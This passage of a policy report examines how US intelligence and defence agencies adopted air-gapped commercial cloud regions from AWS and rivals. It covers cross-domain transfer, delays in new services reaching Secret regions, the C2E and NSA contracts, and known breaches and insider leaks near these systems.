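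3. The company uploads the program to AWS storage outside the classified region and requests a transfer.
4. The cross-domain system scans for viruses, inspects the contents and keeps a record. It stops anything that looks suspicious and anything it does not recognise.
5. The program arrives in storage inside the region.
6. Cleared staff test it there and install it. They need to test it again because the classified region may have different settings and services, and a large change may need the authorising official's agreement.

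For years, staff did much of the transfer between unclassified and classified computers by hand, burning files onto CDs and carrying them across, according to Mohseni (2025), *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*. In June 2025 DISA announced that its software developers could instead use AWS's cross-domain system between an unclassified Level 5 network and a classified Level 6 one. Some software doesn't need to be transferred, because Amazon has a team that develops and deploys tools on the air-gapped networks themselves, according to its recruitment page, *Security on a global scale*.

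Step 4 is good at catching ordinary malware and badly formed files, but it is much less likely to catch a back door that someone at the database company wrote into the source code. Once compiled, the back door looks like any other part of the program, and the signature proves only that the program came from that company. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists supply-chain attackers and careless developers among the threats to these systems, and warns against treating a cross-domain solution as sufficient protection by itself.

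### Why it is easier to move data up than down

Security staff call the more sensitive network the "high side" and the less sensitive one the "low side". According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, traffic from the low side to the high side mainly threatens the high side's integrity and availability, because it could carry malware that corrupts data or shuts the network down. Copying an unclassified file up reveals no secret, since everyone on the high side has permission to read it. Traffic going down threatens confidentiality, because it could carry classified information to people who aren't cleared to see it.

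A one-way link makes moving data up to the high side safer still, because malware that gets through can do damage but cannot send data back by the same route. The Centre describes an attack in which a hacker gets malicious software to the high side and then has it leak secrets through a return path. Without a return path, the hacker needs an accomplice or some other way to get the secrets out.

For a file going down, the checker has to establish that it contains no secrets, which is much harder because it depends on what the contents mean. A place and a date might be harmless in one report and expose an informant in another. Somebody may also have hidden information deliberately, for example by making tiny changes to the colours in a photograph. The Centre says there are "effectively unlimited methods" of hiding data like this, and that a system which handles complex files is unlikely to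 remove the risk entirely. Short messages in a fixed format are easier to check because there are fewer places to hide data.

Mistakes in transferring data to a lower classification level are also hard to correct. DISA calls the arrival of classified data on an unauthorised system a "data spill" and requires an immediate report and response. Staff can wipe or destroy an ordinary computer's disk, but cloud storage software may have spread copies across many disks that other customers are using. DISA's remedy is to delete the encryption key, which makes every copy unreadable. This works only if the customer had already encrypted the data with a separate key.

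The same asymmetry affects the cloud company's everyday work. When a service fails in a commercial region, the engineers who wrote it can study the error logs. Logs from a classified region may contain classified information, so the company cannot simply send those engineers a copy. Cleared staff inside presumably have to diagnose the fault themselves or describe it in terms that are safe to share.

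### What the two sides still share

Complete separation would have cut the agencies off from the commercial development they were paying for. AWS says its firewall service has the same capabilities in the Secret region as in commercial ones. Microsoft says it developed Azure Government Secret with the same principles and architecture as its commercial cloud. These statements strongly suggest that each company maintains one codebase and adapts it for classified use.

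Classified regions do not behave exactly like commercial ones. One product advertised on AWS's marketplace imitates AWS's classified regions and Azure Government Secret so that developers can test whether their programs will run there. According to its AWS listing, the product identifies requests that would fail and suggests changes to the code.

Sharing code with the commercial cloud can improve the classified region's security, because when one of the many commercial customers finds a flaw, the company's repair can benefit the agencies too. But until that repair reaches the classified region, the region has a flaw that outsiders may know about. A hostile intelligence service can also open an ordinary AWS account and study the commercial version for as long as it likes.

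Other companies' code also crosses into the classified cloud. AWS opened its software marketplace in the Secret region with 170 products from 30 suppliers, extending one it had run for the intelligence agencies since 2016. Each supplier has its own programmers and commercial network, where an attacker could try to tamper with the product. In 2013, Amazon declined to certify that this kind of software was free of viruses.

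The origin of the hardware is harder to establish. The classified regions probably use much the same equipment as the commercial ones, from the same factories. A cloud company designs and buys chips, servers and network equipment for its whole business, and a separate production line for a few government regions would be slow and expensive. Directive 503 also requires officials to treat the supply chain as part of a system's security risk, which would be unnecessary if the government controlled the supply chain.

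The classified and commercial clouds also have many of the same designers and the same senior managers. How much the company controls can vary, though. In what DISA's guide calls a managed service, the customer decides on the technology and operating procedures, whereas the company decides in an ordinary cloud service. A copy of a commercial cloud on Defense Department premises can count as a managed service. The CIA's arrangement, which put Amazon's design on government premises, was a mixture of the two.

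So the two clouds keep their operations and data separate but share most of the product and its supply chain. This makes some attacks much harder than others. Stealing an AWS employee's commercial password gives an attacker no access inside a classified region. An attacker who corrupts a widely used component before it goes through the checks might get malicious code inside, but would still have to find a way to get the secrets out.

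### What the separation costs

Keeping the two clouds apart takes money and paperwork. AWS says in a paper on cross-domain systems that they are expensive to own and often need a lot of customisation for each use, and that even changing the rules of an approved system can be cumbersome. AWS was promoting its own service as the alternative, so it had reason to stress these problems. It also advertises help for software suppliers entering its classified regions, and promises to cut document preparation from months to weeks and deployment from years to months, which suggests how long suppliers normally wait.

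The delays to AWS's own services are easier to measure. AWS (2024) announced that its Secret region now had Organizations, which lets a customer manage many accounts together and apply the same security policies to all. The next year, AWS (2025) announced DataSync there in May, which copies files between a customer's own storage and AWS, and AWS (2025) announced Network Firewall in August, which filters a customer's network traffic. Bedrock, the service for running AI models, followed in November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025).

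| Service | General commercial launch | Announced for the Secret region | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations | February 2017 | 26 December 2024 | 7 years 10 months |
| DataSync | November 2018 | 8 May 2025 | 6 years 5 months |
| Network Firewall | November 2020 | 8 August 2025 | 4 years 9 months |
| Bedrock | September 2023 | 22 November 2025 | 2 years 2 months |

These waits are long for a cloud whose main attraction was access to new commercial technology. The CIA's plan for C2E proposed three months for services that the agencies considered a priority, and all four took far longer. Organizations and Network Firewall are security tools. Because the Secret region was kept separate for its protection, its users had to find substitutes for these tools or work without them for years, while commercial customers had them.

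These four services are a small, non-random sample. The basic computing and storage services had to be there when the region opened in 2017, and they do not appear in such announcements. Organizations and DataSync were already on sale by the end of 2018, so part of their delay may reflect a decision about what to offer first in a new region. Low demand could explain some of the rest. AWS may also have let some customers use a service before announcing it. The dates show how long the agencies' users waited, but not how much of the wait was due to security checks.

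AI models can reach a classified region much faster than the service that runs them. The Bedrock service took more than two years to reach the Secret region. It opened there with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, a version of an Anthropic model for government customers, less than eight weeks after Anthropic released the commercial Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025.

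## How did the arrangement spread, and what did it deliver?

Until 2021, AWS was the only commercial cloud approved to hold Top Secret data, so agencies had no commercial alternative when a service was slow to reach its Top Secret region. The CIA opened the way for rivals with C2E, the contract it awarded in November 2020. They arrived slowly, and the NSA's largest known cloud contract still went to AWS.

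### From one supplier to five

C2E replaced a single supplier with five: AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. Agencies issue task orders, or requests for specific pieces of work, and the five can compete for them. A place on the contract therefore mostly gives a company the right to bid, for up to 15 years. Task orders can cover infrastructure, platforms or finished software, and technical help with any of them. In 2020 the CIA also planned to hire at least one other firm to help the agencies connect the different clouds and manage them together, according to Washington Technology.

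Cornillie, in *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*, traces the estimate of "tens of billions" of dollars for C2E to a briefing the CIA gave suppliers in 2019. That forecast predates the award and doesn't show what the agencies have since spent. At the time of the award, the CIA had not disclosed an exact ceiling and would not confirm how many companies had won. The names of the five winners became public through news reports and the companies themselves.

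Cornillie suggests two reasons why the CIA wanted several suppliers. Organisations had become better at managing work across more than one cloud, which made using several more practical than it had been in 2013. A contract with several winners also leaves fewer losing bidders with a reason to sue.

In 2017 the Defense Department launched the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) programme, worth up to $10 billion, which it meant to award to a single company. Oracle and IBM brought legal challenges, and Amazon went to court after Microsoft won the contract in 2019. The department gave up and cancelled the award in July 2021.

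The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), looks much more like C2E. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have competed since 2022 for up to $9 billion of orders at every classification level. MeriTalk's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* reports that the department had placed more than $3.9 billion of orders by the end of its last fiscal year. When the Navy announced further orders in June 2026, it listed a lower risk of "single point dependencies" among the benefits, according to DVIDS's *Department of the Navy announces cloud computing task orders for Joint Warfighting* (2026).

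### How long the rivals took

Companies on C2E still needed accreditation before they could hold Top Secret data, and in November 2020 only AWS had it. Microsoft was one level below and working towards it. The others announced their approvals over the following three and a half years.

| Company | Approval to hold the intelligence agencies' Top Secret data | Time since the C2E award |
|---|---|---|
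| AWS | 2014 | Six years earlier |
| Microsoft | Announced August 2021 | 9 months |
| Oracle | Announced August 2023 | 2 years 9 months |
| Google | Announced April 2024 | 3 years 5 months |

IBM, the fifth company on the contract, does not appear to have announced a Top Secret cloud.

According to Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions*, its regions opened with more than 60 services in buildings that met the standards for SCIFs. Nextgov's *Oracle’s cloud network gains top secret approval with intelligence agencies* (2023) reports that Oracle had obtained the Air Force's approval for similar data in February 2022, 18 months before the intelligence agencies gave theirs. Oracle planned to offer 50 services.

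Google's product, by contrast, is an air-gapped system that agencies "host, control, and manage" themselves, according to Palmer in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*. SiliconANGLE (2024) calls it a miniature version of Google Cloud for a customer's own data centre. The agency gets Google's software without depending on Google's staff to run a distant region, but it presumably has to do more of the work itself.

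These approvals strengthen the first premise of the argument from precedent, that a state can get such a copy built. Three of Amazon's competitors have now met the same standard, which makes it less likely that Amazon's success depended on an unusual company or an unusually determined group of CIA officials. But Microsoft's approval came seven years after AWS's, and Google's came almost ten years after. The work itself took some of that time, and a lack of demand probably explains some of the rest, since C2S gave the agencies no contract under which to buy a rival's cloud. A government that wanted several AI companies to build facilities of this kind could not expect them all to be ready at the same time.

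### What Amazon's head start did to competition

The security requirements most clearly hurt Oracle, which the Defense Department disqualified from JEDI in 2018 because it had none of the required facilities for Secret and Top Secret data. When the department cancelled JEDI three years later, its acting chief information officer, John Sherman, said Microsoft and AWS were still the only companies able to meet its requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Amazon to Split Contract as $10 Billion Deal Canceled*. The facilities requirement made sense for security, but it also left very few companies able to compete for a $10 billion contract.

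The advantage had limits, however. Microsoft won JEDI nearly two years before it announced its own Top Secret approval, so the Defense Department was evidently willing to choose a company still working toward that level over one that had reached it in 2014.

As the first commercial host of classified data, AWS also became a sought-after partner for software companies that wanted to sell to national security agencies, according to Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to ‘phenomenal partnership’ between AWS and the intel*. Palantir, Salesforce and Anthropic all chose to work with AWS, partly because it could deploy their software behind an air gap. This kind of lead tends to reinforce itself, because software companies prefer the cloud that agencies already use, and their programs then attract more agencies.

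Public information isn't enough to determine whether the agencies paid more because AWS had no rival. They had some protection, since AWS had offered them fixed prices while it was still competing with IBM. Slow delivery and a lack of alternatives may have harmed them more than high prices did.

### The NSA chooses a single supplier

In November 2020, while the CIA was adding suppliers, the NSA asked for bids on a contract for a single supplier. The contract, which had the procurement name WildandStormy, was mainly for a cloud to hold Top Secret compartmented intelligence. For years the NSA had collected intercepted communications and other intelligence in a data store it ran itself, and it now wanted to move some of the most valuable material to a cloud company's servers.

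As with C2S, most of what the public knows about the contract comes from a losing bidder's protest. GAO's *Microsoft Corporation* (2021) lists a five-year term with an option for five more years. The maximum was $10 billion, but the guaranteed minimum was only $1 million.

Four companies entered. In the first stage, each had to load a program supplied by the NSA onto its ordinary commercial cloud and run four tests within set times, one of which was 161 minutes. The program performed a breadth-first search, which explores a network by starting at one point and working outwards one step at a time. Intelligence agencies can use this to trace links between people or devices. Only AWS and Microsoft passed. The CIA had used a similar method in 2013, when it marked IBM down for failing to demonstrate auto-scaling in IBM's existing cloud.

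Of the two finalists, AWS offered to build Top Secret regions for the NSA alone, while Microsoft offered data centres that the NSA would share with other intelligence agencies. The NSA official who made the award called this difference a "key differentiator", because Microsoft had not explained whose work would come first if several agencies needed the same machines at once. GAO found the concern reasonable.

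That reasoning is in tension with one of the main attractions of cloud computing. A shared pool is cheap and flexible because its customers rarely all need it at the same moment. The NSA evidently doubted that this would hold for intelligence agencies, which might all become busy in the same crisis. Its worry was about capacity and priority, and GAO's account does not suggest that it thought sharing with other intelligence agencies was insecure.

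GAO nevertheless upheld Microsoft's protest in October 2021, because it found two serious errors in how the NSA had compared the bids.

The first concerned new services. The NSA scored each bidder on its plan for "technical parity", which meant keeping its classified cloud level with its commercial one. Microsoft's services commonly move from the commercial cloud to the unclassified government cloud, then to the Secret cloud and finally to the Top Secret cloud. The NSA's evaluators concluded that a contract obliged Microsoft to get DISA's approval before any service could reach the Top Secret cloud, and they feared that DISA's priorities would delay the NSA's work. But no such contract existed, and Microsoft's proposal did not make DISA's approval a condition for Top Secret services. The NSA later admitted that it had assumed the contract existed.

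The other error concerned latency, the time data takes to travel to a data centre and back. Microsoft mostly reported times measured at its existing data centres, including the delay that network equipment adds. AWS's data centres did not exist yet, so it estimated the time light would take to travel through the fibre and left out the equipment delay. The NSA compared the two sets of figures as if they measured the same thing and gave AWS credit for being faster. GAO thought the results would have been very similar if both companies had calculated latency the same way.

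The NSA re-evaluated the bids and chose AWS again, as Washington Technology's *NSA re-awards secret $10 billion contract to Amazon* (2022) reports. Its reasons are not public. AWS's head start does not fully explain the result, since Microsoft had more of its data centres already built. AWS's offer of regions for the NSA's exclusive use may have mattered more.

In 2013 the CIA's Gus Hunt had counted on the NSA's own cloud to keep the agencies from depending on a single provider. Under WildandStormy, the NSA began moving some of the material in its systems to the company that ran the CIA's cloud. The agencies had more suppliers to choose from, but two of the largest agencies, the CIA and the NSA, had come to rely more heavily on that company.

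### Allies and nuclear weapons

Two close American allies have made similar purchases. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2021 that AWS would host classified material for Britain's main intelligence agencies, GCHQ, MI5 and MI6. In July 2024 the Australian government announced that AWS would build a Top Secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies, for A$2 billion over about a decade. The deals show that other governments found the American example persuasive, but they are weaker evidence of how well the product works than a published assessment would be.

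The model has also spread to nuclear secrets. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced a cloud with AWS for Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a separate legal category that covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and the production of the material inside them. According to NNSA (2026), the cloud will connect the agency's laboratories and factories so that the people who design weapon parts and those who make them can use the same tools. It will also run simulations and the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science.

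NNSA calls this the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" to process such data, which appears to mean a single approval covering the whole organisation. A spokesperson told FedScoop that this type of classified data is unique to the agency's mission. The nuclear complex already had another classified cloud. Sandia Lab News (2025), the newspaper of one of the weapons laboratories, described a Microsoft Secret cloud with Office 365 that staff across the complex used to work together on classified projects.

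The nuclear agency's decision is a useful sign of official confidence, because a stolen weapon design would remain dangerous for decades. But the cloud opened only recently and has no track record yet.

### What the customers say

In December 2024 the chief information officers of the CIA and the NSA spoke together in Las Vegas about the past ten years. La'Naia Jones of the CIA called the relationship with AWS "phenomenal" and said "we would not be here today" without it. She thought AWS had taken the real risk in 2013, which fits with how much of its own money Amazon put into the first region.

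Scott Fear of the NSA said his agency was "three, maybe four years" into moving its work to Amazon's cloud and was bringing new data centres online. Getting new technology into the NSA's air-gapped systems had always been difficult, and he hoped the cloud would make it easier. He also valued access to the industry's multibillion-dollar investments.

They spoke at re:Invent, Amazon's annual conference, alongside an AWS vice president. Officials at a supplier's conference are unlikely to dwell on problems, and Nextgov's report of the event contains no figures for savings, reliability or the share of work that had moved to the cloud. Their praise does show that the people running these systems were willing to be publicly associated with the company. The agencies' spending decisions are better evidence. The CIA kept AWS as a supplier when it replaced C2S, and the NSA chose the company twice.

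At the same event, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, announced that its product was running with accreditation in AWS's Top Secret region, years after it first approached AWS about the idea. This was an example of what the agencies had wanted to buy. Salesforce could adapt one version of its product for both the public cloud and the air-gapped one, instead of asking a contractor to install and run a separate copy on an agency's premises.

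### What has not moved

Amazon gave a less favorable account 18 months later, in June 2026, when it announced an offer of up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 at its government conference in Washington. It wrote that many of the intelligence agencies' workloads (programs and their data) "have yet to migrate," and it blamed migration costs for keeping some of them on the agencies' own machines.

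Amazon was trying to sell the move, so it had a reason to stress how much was left, but it probably would not have offered $1 billion if little remained. Twelve years after the Top Secret region opened, a substantial amount of the agencies' computing was still elsewhere. The exact amount is unknown, as is the share that should move. Some old systems may be close to retirement or depend on special equipment that a general-purpose cloud does not provide.

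The agencies will get the credits through C2E. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) reports that AWS modelled the offer on a deal from the previous August that promised federal agencies up to $1 billion in discounts through 2028. An intelligence agency earns credits only when it reaches agreed migration milestones. The trade publication Channel Dive considers it an open question whether this will change the agencies' behaviour, since classified systems can be slow to modernise and an agency that misses its milestones gets nothing.

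Delay may be a bigger obstacle than money. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, spoke at the same conference. According to his prepared text, CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), the average time to acquire a new piece of technology for the whole agency before he took office was "as long as 24 months", and a security assessment then took at least another nine. The process often lasted three years or more, by which time, Ratcliffe said, the technology was out of date.

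These figures cover technology in general, so they do not measure how long AWS's services took to arrive. Ratcliffe was also describing the period before his own reforms, so he had a reason to make it sound bad. Even so, the figures matter for the claim that the copy kept pace with the commercial product. The CIA bought a commercial cloud in 2013 to get new technology quickly, and more than ten years later its director was describing waits of three years. A cloud company can install a new product faster, but it has much less influence over how long officials take to buy and approve it.

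The CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. Ratcliffe said it had made nearly 400 in the previous six months. He gave no new target for the security assessments that follow, and the number of purchases does not show how soon officers could use what the agency bought.

Amazon's summary of the speech claims more than the CIA's prepared remarks. It says the CIA has already cut acquisition times "from 12–24 months to under six", whereas the prepared remarks describe six months as a goal. It also says Ratcliffe confirmed that the CIA would use the migration credits, which the prepared remarks don't mention. He may have departed from his text, but FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, which covered the speech, attributes the news about the credits to Amazon. The prepared remarks are the safer guide to what the CIA has committed to.

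### Is there any independent evidence?

In 2015 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies began an audit of their move to the shared cloud. The audit plan appears in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Director of National Intelligence*, and emptywheel's *A Whole Lot of Inspector General Scrutiny on Intelligence Community Networks* (2016), a post on a national security blog, reproduces the passage. A survey of ten intelligence organisations had suggested that they might be interpreting the rules differently or might not fully understand what they had to do. The inspector general warned that a weakness in one organisation could put all the others at risk.

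The audit was to examine the organisations' plans, their progress and how each approved its systems for the cloud, with a report due by the end of 2016. The preliminary survey findings suggest that some customers were not well prepared to use the cloud a year after it opened.

GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) is the nearest independent study on cost. GAO interviewed senior officials at 24 federal agencies, including the Defense Department, of which the NSA is part, but not the CIA or ODNI. Officials at 17 agencies said that controlling cloud costs had forced them to change how they managed technology. Suppliers charge by use, so a program left on by mistake keeps adding to the bill. Fifteen agencies had trouble finding cloud services with the necessary approval, and ten struggled to hire people with the right skills.

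GAO wanted to report how much agencies had committed to cloud contracts, but found the government's procurement data too imprecise to calculate a total. Since auditors could not do this for agencies with mostly public budgets, outsiders have little hope of doing it for the CIA. The Defense Department also has trouble tracking its own cloud spending. In March 2026 its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told Congress that JWCC's successor would improve financial oversight (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon wants greater visibility into cloud spending with JWCC Next overhaul*, 2026).

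The CIA has not published a figure for the intelligence agencies' orders under C2E comparable to the $3.9 billion for JWCC, or said how the orders divide among the five companies. There is also no public comparison between the cost of the commercial cloud and that of the data centres it was meant to replace, so Hunt's claim, made before the first contract existed, that it would save money has not been publicly tested.

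Lock-in, where a customer's systems depend so heavily on one supplier that leaving becomes very expensive, is similarly hard to measure. An agency that has built a program around AWS's databases and permission settings would probably have to rewrite parts of it for Microsoft's or Oracle's cloud. It would also have to copy the data across, retrain its staff and get the new version approved. Rivals can compete on equal terms for new projects, so C2E may have produced real competition there but very little for the programs that agencies moved to AWS before 2021.

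In GAO's study, 11 of the 24 agencies said that using several cloud companies had brought new technical problems, such as getting the clouds to work together. Having more suppliers makes an agency less dependent on any one of them, but the agency has to pay for people who understand each cloud and for software to connect the clouds.

An agency earns Amazon's credits only by moving its work to AWS. Amazon presents the credits as a way to escape "rigid vendor lock-in", meaning dependence on the suppliers of agencies' old on-site systems. But a competitor that wants the same work will have to match the subsidy now or persuade the agency to pay for a second move later.

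## Has the separation held against spies, insiders and mistakes?

At an AWS conference in Washington in June 2017, John Edwards, then the CIA's chief information officer, said that nothing in the cyber world was "totally invincible" but that the agency's Amazon-run cloud came "pretty close". He said the CIA had taken an already hardened cloud and "dropped it behind our guards, gates and guns" (Defense One, *CIA's Cloud is 'Pretty Close' to Invincible, CIO Says*, 2017). Three months earlier, WikiLeaks had begun publishing details of the CIA's hacking tools, which a CIA programmer had copied from a closed network that was also behind the agency's guards and gates.

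Edwards was mostly describing a defence against outsiders. The cloud had no connection to the internet, and the CIA and AWS had together added further protections. In the same speech, he said that more than 4,000 developers were using the cloud's programming tools, and that staff could choose from over 100 applications in its marketplace and try them on the agency's data within minutes. Defences against outsiders do not reveal whether one of those developers is a spy or one of those applications has a dangerous flaw.

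### How much does silence prove?

No breach of a Secret or Top Secret commercial cloud region, at AWS or its rivals, appears to be publicly known. AWS opened its first Top Secret region in 2014, so its record covers 12 years.

Those 12 years would be stronger evidence if the public could expect to hear about a failure. The government would almost certainly classify the details of a breach, because a hostile intelligence service could learn from them which of its methods the Americans had noticed, and the thief would have no reason to announce it either.

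The government might not know about every theft. A CIA programmer copied the agency's hacking tools in 2016, and the agency learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. An internal CIA review, which Senator Ron Wyden released in part in 2020, concluded that if a foreign state had taken the material and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known.

The absence of public reports is only weak evidence that no serious breach has happened. As a rough calculation, suppose someone thinks such a breach is as likely as not, and expects four out of five to stay secret. Hearing of none should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 44%. The absence of reports is stronger evidence against failures that are hard to hide. The world would probably know if someone had posted the contents of the CIA's cloud online, whereas a foreign service could be quietly reading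 them without the public finding out.

Failures near the boundary are more informative. The table lists six, none of which is a known breach of an air-gapped commercial region.

| Case | System | Classification | Who got in, or could have | What failed | Commercial cloud? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, 2013 | NSA networks | Up to Top Secret | A contractor | Personnel security, limits on access | No |
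| Vault 7, taken in 2016 | CIA software development network | Classified | A CIA programmer | Personnel security, limits on access, monitoring | No |
| Teixeira, 2022–23 | Intelligence network at an air base | Up to Top Secret | An Air National Guard computer technician | Personnel security, supervision | None known |
| Microsoft email theft, 2023 | Microsoft's commercial email service | Unclassified | Hackers linked to China | Separation of accounts | Yes |
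| Digital escorts, until 2025 | Microsoft's cloud for the Defense Department | Sensitive but unclassified | Engineers in China could have | Staff vetting, government approval | Yes |
| Cloud One, 2026 | Air Force platform on four companies' clouds | Reportedly no classified systems | Unknown hackers | Reportedly a software flaw, then slow detection | Yes |

### The 2023 theft of officials' email

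In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people on Microsoft's commercial cloud. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The department said these were unclassified, but some of the accounts belonged to staff preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing.

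The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that studied major cyber incidents. The review explains that when a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key so that the mail server can recognise it as genuine. The hackers had obtained one of these keys and could sign tokens for themselves.

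The key should not have worked on government accounts. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts, which used a different identity system from business and government accounts. But Microsoft later gave its customers a single place to look up the valid keys for both systems, and did not properly update the software that was supposed to check which system a key belonged to. The mail service therefore accepted a consumer key for a government mailbox. With the key and this flaw, the hackers could open essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service.

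Microsoft had also meant to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic warning for old keys that were still active. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It also found that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, so the case is not evidence that every supplier of classified clouds was equally careless.

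The State Department's security staff discovered the theft, not Microsoft. They used an alert they had written for a detailed access log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had got the key, but still did not know by the time of the board's report. In September 2023 the company had announced that the key probably leaked in a "crash dump", a copy of a failed program's memory. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but took six months to correct the statement. During that time, customers judging whether the cloud was safe were relying on an unsupported explanation.

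An air gap would very probably have stopped this attack, because the hackers reached the mailboxes over the internet, and a forged pass is useless without access to the server. The case is more worrying for a partition without an air gap. Microsoft's two kinds of account also had separate keys and systems, but a mistake in shared software undid the separation. AWS's GovCloud may have better safeguards, but it too depends on software to separate its accounts from commercial ones.

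### Engineers in China and their escorts

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, just below the level for Secret data. They held unclassified but sensitive information, including material that directly supports military operations. The department's rules allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle this information.

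Microsoft satisfied the rule with "digital escorts", people with security clearances who entered commands into the government's system so that foreign engineers did not work on it directly. An engineer in China would offer to fix a problem, meet an escort in the United States on a video call, choose the commands and send them to the escort to enter.

The escorts often could not judge what they were entering. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. About 50 escorts at one contractor, Insight Global, handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft staff in China. The company advertised the job at $18 an hour and up, and required a Secret clearance but not technical expertise.

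Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it had an internal process for reviewing requests. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the arrangement, said that activity logs and other controls left minimal risk. But Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the NSA, said that as a spy he would have seen it as a route to "extremely valuable access". ProPublica did not establish that anyone had used the arrangement for an attack.

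The government's approval process should have caught this, but officials can accept a risk on the government's behalf only if someone has disclosed it. Microsoft said it had told officials about the escorts. However, the security plan it gave the Defense Department, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, said, "I probably should have known about this."

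Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department work soon after the first report, according to ProPublica. ProPublica also reported that in September 2025 the department banned the practice for all its cloud suppliers and told them to record maintenance by foreign engineers. The record-keeping rule suggests that engineers in other countries may still take part. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which serves other parts of the government.

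The same practice would break the rules for a Secret region, where everyone with access must be a US citizen. But the pressures that led to it exist there too. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with officials on Microsoft's behalf, said that hiring Americans to maintain the whole federal cloud would have made it too expensive. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said that only the people who worked on a service knew how to repair it. Many of them work on the commercial side. When they write a repair for a classified region, the cleared staff who install it may understand it little better than an escort would. However, the staff have more time to test the repair, and the outside engineer cannot see the result.

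### The breach of Cloud One

On 27 November 2026 Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. The Air Force started Cloud One in 2017 to run its applications on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. One of these applications combines air defence radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites (Stone and Satter, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*).

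The Air Force discovered the intrusion during an upgrade, about a month before the report. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took anything. One source said they had used an unidentified software flaw, according to ThreatRoundup's *Air Force’s Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026), a summary of the early coverage. Reuters reported that they had reached the platform's control plane, the software administrators use to manage the rest of the platform. In Minadeo (2026), *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach*, Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared this to getting hold of a television's remote control.

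*New details on the hack of the Air Force cloud computing system* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes a single anonymous source who called the breach "a minor nuisance" and said that it had not affected classified or mission-critical systems and that the military had dealt with the threat. The Air Force has declined to discuss the breach. The source may well be right about the classified systems, but it seems to have been too early to call the damage minor, because Reuters was reporting access to the control plane and investigators were still at work.

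Cloud One is a layer that the Air Force and its contractors built on top of Amazon's cloud and the other three. The flaw could have been in that layer, so the breach does not show that any of the four clouds failed. A classified region could have the same kind of flaw, because an agency can install badly secured software on a well-secured cloud.

The most troubling detail is that the hackers got in early in 2026 and the Air Force apparently didn't notice until the autumn. Nicolas Chaillan, who ran the service's software programme until 2021 and has criticised it since, told Minadeo that the service should detect such intrusions "in minutes, let alone days". Rajic asked how well the military could be protecting its classified systems if hackers reached this one so easily. Those systems have different barriers, so the breach is weak evidence about them and better evidence about monitoring.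 Both the State Department's discovery in 2023 and the Air Force's in 2026 depended on someone noticing something that routine defences had missed.

In another breach that month, hackers got into a system that the CIA and ODNI use to analyse public information, such as news and satellite images. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said the hack did not involve classified networks. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress pointed out that a spy could still learn a good deal from what analysts were searching for. Such a system has to be connected to the internet to do its job, so the agencies cannot simply air-gap it.

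### People who already had access

The largest known losses of classified material in this period came from people with clearances. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the NSA, copied a huge number of documents from the agency's networks and gave some to journalists. The CIA's Amazon cloud was not involved, because it went online the following year.

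The CIA's commercial cloud was running by 2016, when CIA programmer Joshua Schulte took the hacking tools that WikiLeaks published as "Vault 7", but he took them from a network that the CIA ran itself. The agency's internal review found that its users had shared administrators' passwords, that controls on removable storage were ineffective, and that old data stayed available to users indefinitely. A court later sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for espionage and other crimes.

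Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance to maintain networks at his base. He used it to read intelligence reports unrelated to his job, and from 2022 he shared them with friends on the chat service Discord, first by typing them out and later by photographing printed pages. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had seen worrying behaviour and did not report all of it. The public case against Teixeira does not involve a commercial cloud, although the files he read could conceivably have been stored on one.

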